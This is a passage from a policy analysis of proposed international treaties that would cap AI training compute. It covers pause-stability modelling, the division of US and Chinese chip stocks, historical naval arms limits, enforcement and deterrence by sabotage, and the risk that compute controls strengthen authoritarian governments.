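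*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that very heavy use of a model might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. A model that is dangerous even in ordinary use is a greater worry. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage, so a government that deleted one could hardly prove that no copies remained. If such a model could do AI research, it could also speed up algorithmic progress without any large training run. A compute limit is therefore much more useful before such a model exists.

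The world's capacity for running AI agents also grew by a factor of 4.6 in the past year, according to Epoch AI. If it kept growing at that rate during a two-year halt to training, people could run about 21 times as many agents at the end as at the start.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

New chips create a further problem if countries stop developing AI but keep building data centres. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, two countries pause when one is six months ahead. Compute keeps doubling every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

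The country that is behind advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas:

follower's progress per month = own research + 0.106 × remaining gap

If the follower secretly continues its work from the first day of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. That is twice its original lag, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, the gap is the same but it has four times as much compute, so it catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The leader's visible lead stays the same, but the longer the follower waits, the less time the leader has to notice the cheating and restart its own work.

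Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to comply. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each of them, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time 3.2. If *P* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

1.0 × *P* + 3.2 × (1 − *P*)

which is less than 2.5 once *P* exceeds about 32%. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to reach that figure. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, this works only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, and the follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months.

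| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would comply |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
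| The countries are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Shared safety research helps the agreement last because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned 36 months. After month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for a side that cheats to catch up.

These dates rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of the outcomes, the cost of monitoring and the leader's 12-month window for illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the share of progress that comes from copying is derived from them. The assumed compute growth is also rather high. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, but Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and its latest figure is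 2.6. Using 2.6 in Gan's formula for equal countries moves the last month from 12.4 to about 17.

The result depends even more on the assumed risks. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race is so dangerous that a leader who discovered cheating might prefer to keep waiting rather than restart. With those risks in the model, the threat to restart isn't believable for the first six months, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

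Deterrence in this model also leaves a country that cheats at the start of the pause with a 68% chance of success. Cutting that to 10% would impose losses on each side more than three times as large as its gains from cooperating. The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in the main example the leader still reaches the final level of AI first after restarting. But in all of Gan's variants where countries have some time to respond, that time shrinks as chips accumulate.

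### Lowering the cap, limiting chips or restricting research

To hold AI at the same level of ability, a cap would have to fall as fast as algorithms improved. If algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, the threshold for MIRI's ban would have to fall to about 10²³ FLOP after two years and 10²² after four, when the ban would cover a training run the size of AlphaFold's. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, if a secret run on the largest cluster allowed were still to take five years to reach the threshold.

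A schedule fixed in advance could go badly wrong because the rate of progress is so uncertain. If negotiators lowered the cap threefold each year but the right factor was 10, the cap would be 37 times too high after three years. If the right factor was 1.6, the cap would be nearly seven times too low, and scientists would lose models for no reason. Revising the cap regularly based on measured progress would be better, and Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds after the treaty takes effect. A high starting cap leaves more room for cuts. A cap that started at 10²⁷ FLOP and fell threefold a year would take more than six years to reach 10²⁴.

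Limiting chip production is the most direct answer to Gan's problem. If compute stopped growing, a country that cheated late in a pause would have no more chips than one that cheated early. The limit would also slow the growth in inference, and inspectors could check compliance at a small number of factories. But it would do little about better algorithms, since about 80 existing H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

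Of these remedies, only research restrictions would slow algorithmic progress, and they could help without working perfectly. If they cut the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about 11 years instead of four. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed for a secret project. But researchers could move to countries outside the treaty, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified research too. The restrictions would also be far weaker if AI systems could do the research.

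A treaty meant to last two or three years could perhaps work with only production limits and a cap that governments revised often. Scher and colleagues are planning for decades, and over that time a compute limit without research restrictions would almost certainly fail.

### When to lift the limit

Governments would also want to know how a limit could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) covers past agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them includes conditions under which its restrictions would become unnecessary. They mostly have a set duration or a procedure for leaving. START, for example, ran for 15 years and allowed withdrawal on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened a country's supreme interests.

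Finke compares several conditions for raising a compute cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is any safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition but much harder to define. Finke describes an AI system that no tester defeated on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of testing. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days.

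Nobody can yet write good conditions for raising the cap, so Finke recommends a five-year treaty that sets up a new organisation to propose them. The treaty is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to specific cuts. Unlike that convention, the AI treaty would impose limits from the start. The conditions for raising the cap would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and members would have to agree to them. If members couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could also leave on four months' notice, about the time the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

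A fixed cap could weaken a lot in five years. If training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would match one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about half the size of the largest run on record. If it improves by a factor of 10 a year, the model would match a run 200 times the size of that record. The new organisation would therefore need a way to lower the cap during the first five years, as well as conditions for raising it later.

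The plan also favours countries that want the limit to end, because they could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Keeping the limit in force until the members agreed to lift it would remove that advantage, but would give every member a veto over ending it. Finke warns that governments are less likely to join a treaty, and more likely to break it, if they see no way out.

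## Would the United States and China accept a limit, and what would follow a violation?

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit compute or seems close to doing so. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions. For a treaty, they would have to go much further and agree on how many chips each could keep and what the other parties could do to a country that cheated.

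### What the two governments have agreed

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described this as a communication channel, not anything like a treaty. The US trade representative said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

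Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and a White House fact sheet describe the deal in nearly the same terms, although the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. A very large training run might not count as one.

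The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but his wording left the scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start an attack.

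China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is even vaguer. It reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work. The promise resembles a November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both statements are about how armed forces use AI, which outsiders can hardly check, and neither affects how much compute those forces have.

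The planned exchange of testing methods may be more useful for a future treaty. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Engineers who had worked together on tests would be better prepared for inspections if their governments later wanted them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they were expected to concentrate on tariffs.

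### How would they divide the chips?

A cap on training runs would be the same for every country, but to limit national stocks, negotiators would have to decide how many chips each country may own. Epoch AI's customs study estimated that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. If those shares hold for the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the United States has about 14.4 million and China about 2 million. The table shows how four simple rules would affect those stocks.

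| Rule | United States | China | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 14.4 million | 2 million | Neither country adds capacity |
| Equal ceiling of 5 million | 5 million | 5 million | The US gives up 9.4 million, and China may add 3 million |
| Ratio of 5:3, with the US stock unchanged | 14.4 million | 8.6 million | China may add 6.6 million |
| Ratio of 5:3, with China's stock unchanged | 3.3 million | 2 million | The US gives up 11.1 million |

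A freeze is the simplest rule, but it would leave China with one-seventh of the American stock while the treaty lasted. An equal ceiling would require American companies to switch off or hand over most of their chips while China kept building. Each government would probably call the other's preferred rule unfair, and technical evidence can't settle which is right.

The date of a freeze would matter as much as the rule. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, delaying a freeze by a year would leave the United States with about 37 million H100-equivalents and China with about 5 million. The ratio would stay the same, but the gap would grow from 12 million to 32 million. Both countries would also have a reason to buy as many chips as they could before the freeze began.

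Negotiators would then have to decide which country's limit each chip counts towards. An American company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company, so the same chips could count towards any of three countries' limits. Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat chips smuggled into China. If China declared them all, a freeze would make them legal and reward the smuggling. If the treaty excluded them, China would have a reason to keep them hidden.

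### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that rivals can agree on unequal shares. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each.

Japan had asked for a ratio of 10:7 with the United States. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and learned that it would settle for 10:6, so the American negotiators held out for that. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters.

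Unfinished ships caused disputes, as unfinished data centres probably would. The first American proposal would have scrapped the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. Japan insisted that the ship was complete and kept it, and the United States and Britain were allowed extra ships to compensate.

The limit on capital ships held for more than a decade, but competition moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and navies soon began building them to that limit. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

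A ceiling on AI chips could have the same effect. Governments might put more money into CPUs, processors for drones, or chips just below the treaty's performance threshold. These would be poor substitutes for training a frontier model, just as a cruiser was a poor substitute for a battleship, so the ceiling would still have some value. Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they increase what the counted chips can do.

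Chips are also harder to count than battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. A chip ceiling would need inspectors to work, although the naval treaty worked without them.

### Reasons to accept or refuse

The strongest reason for the United States to want a deal is that pausing alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause would last longer, and under a freeze on chips the United States would also keep its large advantage in running existing models.

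The Trump administration prefers to keep the American lead in AI. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. Bessent told CNBC that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under their draft.

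China has more to gain from a training cap, because its leading companies are behind and the cap would let them catch up to the same limit. MIRI's draft would also give Beijing an equal seat on the council governing the agreement. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His position is more welcoming than Kratsios's, but he didn't propose any limit on compute.

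Many in China would suspect a trap. Asia Times (2026) describes state media and commentators who thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. They expected tighter American controls and argued that these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They would see a freeze as a version of the 2022 export controls that China had agreed to. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories and, eventually, to military data centres, where secrecy is an obstacle for both countries.

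The naval treaty suggests that China might accept a smaller share of chips if the United States lifted its export controls and guaranteed supplies up to the agreed number. But American officials have kept those controls out of the talks, and their new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

The offer may also be losing its value. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they may buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind, though he had an interest in saying so. If China becomes self-sufficient in chips, the United States will have much less to offer in return for a limit.

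In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and sees more hope for cooperation on the worst risks. That seems right for now. Scher and colleagues also say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel could be such a first step, but governments can run one for decades without limiting anything.

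### From suspicion to sabotage

Suppose both countries had joined MIRI's treaty, and an employee reported 2,000 H100s at a hidden site in one of them. The other government would first raise its concern with the accused government and the treaty's officials and ask for an explanation. If the answer didn't satisfy it, inspectors could demand to see the site. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says the draft treaty allows such challenge inspections on a 24-hour timeline.

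Under the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the other members could impose trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans if the accused government refused entry or inspectors found the chips. They could then take what the draft calls protective actions, starting with cyberattacks on the project and escalating to seizing, disabling or, in extreme cases, destroying its hardware. Members would have to limit the harm to anyone else, and they could not use such an attack as a pretext for seizing territory or overthrowing a government.

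Whether these steps are fast enough depends on how much computing the hidden chips could do. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. Sanctions usually take months or years to change a government's policy, so the training run would finish long before they worked. But the same site would need about 20 years to match the largest run on record, which would leave plenty of time to negotiate if the aim is to stop a frontier model. Bombing such a site to enforce the lower limit would be far more dangerous than the model it was training.

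Members would also have difficulty judging intentions. Under the treaty text, violators are presumed to want superintelligence, so a biology institute that passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mistake would face the same suspicion as a secret weapons project. Members would need a separate, milder procedure for accidents.

Enforcement would be hardest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would at first be the only members of the draft's governing council, so the council could hardly act against either one if it was the suspect. The other would have to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might instead consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In Gan's model, leaders would also have less time to decide as chips accumulated.

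A country could also leave openly. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal, a withdrawing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence, and would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. This rule is sensible for a small country, but it's hard to imagine the United States helping to disable more than 14 million H100-equivalents when it withdrew. With only a million of them, it could repeat the largest training run on record in about two weeks.

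Destroying the chips at the start would give other countries far more warning of a breakout. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. Their proposal would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they accept that this makes a sudden breakout easier.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in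 return.

Under MAIM, a state would hold back from trying to dominate the others through AI because it would expect them to wreck the project. Rivals could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, openly attack its computers or power supply and, in the end, bomb its data centres. The paper argues that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are so vulnerable to spying and sabotage.

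MAIM wouldn't require anyone to count chips or open a military site, and biologists could train models of any size, as long as rivals didn't find them threatening. These are large advantages over MIRI's draft. But MAIM's most violent steps are much the same as the draft's protective actions, and each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, whereas under MIRI's draft everyone would know the limits in advance.

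Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments may fail to see a dangerous project in time or mistake a harmless one for a threat. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt that sabotage would work reliably and warn that it could lead to war. Both objections are serious. During the Cold War each side could see a nuclear test or count missile silos, but an AI breakthrough may cause no visible change to the building where it happens.

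Sabotage may also only delay a project. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. AI developers could keep copies of a model in several places and restart training elsewhere. The American stock of AI chips is large enough for 144 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, so disabling one would leave most of the country's capacity intact.

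The threat of attack could even make a treaty harder to verify. A government that expected attacks would have good reason to hide its chips or spread them among small sites that are hard to spot by satellite. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and they see a role for inspections that confirm compliance without revealing secrets. With those inspections, MAIM would look more like a way to enforce a treaty than an alternative to one.

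### Countries that stay outside

If the United States and China hold 82% of AI compute, everyone else has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Only 2% of those, around 80,000, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Scher and colleagues think a deal that bound only the United States and China would probably hold for a couple of years before the next-best developer caught up with today's frontier.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants the countries with the most chips to join the treaty early. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for useful AI, and poorer members would also get technical help and money. Countries that stayed out couldn't buy chips or chip-making equipment from members, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Without the import ban, companies outside the treaty could undercut those that had to pay for monitoring.

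Control over supply is the most convincing part of this plan, because no country outside such a coalition could make comparable chips soon. MIRI also expects the outsiders' existing chips to break down or become obsolete. But at the Illinois supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, fewer than 5% would fail in ten years, although the rate could rise as the chips aged. Members would therefore be relying mainly on obsolescence, which matters less if their own treaty stops them from making much better chips.

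Researchers are harder to contain than chips, and a few experts who moved abroad could give a small programme much of what it lacked. MIRI's proposal would make it illegal for citizens of member countries to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, and they could be arrested even if they had moved. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, making them more expensive for another country to recruit.

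MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can treat countries that defy international rules. Severe sanctions didn't make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and repeated sabotage didn't end Iran's nuclear programme. But both cases show that pressure can make a project slower and more expensive, which may be enough if the treaty only needs to last a few years.

### Would control of chips help authoritarian governments?

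A treaty that put all large computers in monitored buildings and tracked AI researchers in a register would give governments powers they could abuse. Each state would control the facilities on its own territory, so it could refuse computing time to a newspaper or an opposition party. Its police could meanwhile keep using existing AI models for surveillance, because the proposed limits would leave those models in place. A government could also use the register to watch its critics.

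Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could aid authoritarian rule, but think racing to superintelligence is a much greater risk. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold more power than anyone in history. They add that the United States already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

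This reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who thinks it is decades away or impossible would get very little benefit from accepting new surveillance. The suggested safeguards would also work much better in countries with independent courts. International inspectors could check whether a Chinese data centre was training a forbidden model, but the draft gives them no authority to stop it from running a permitted model that identifies dissidents.

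The limit on unmonitored clusters affects how freely people could use AI. The largest open models fit on 16 H100s, so a small organisation could still run a capable AI without permission. If algorithms kept improving and governments lowered the limit to match, small organisations would lose some of that freedom. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, but consider monitoring them morally undesirable. They would instead restrict AI research. This would burden the people able to do that research, whom they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands, rather than everyone who owns a computer.
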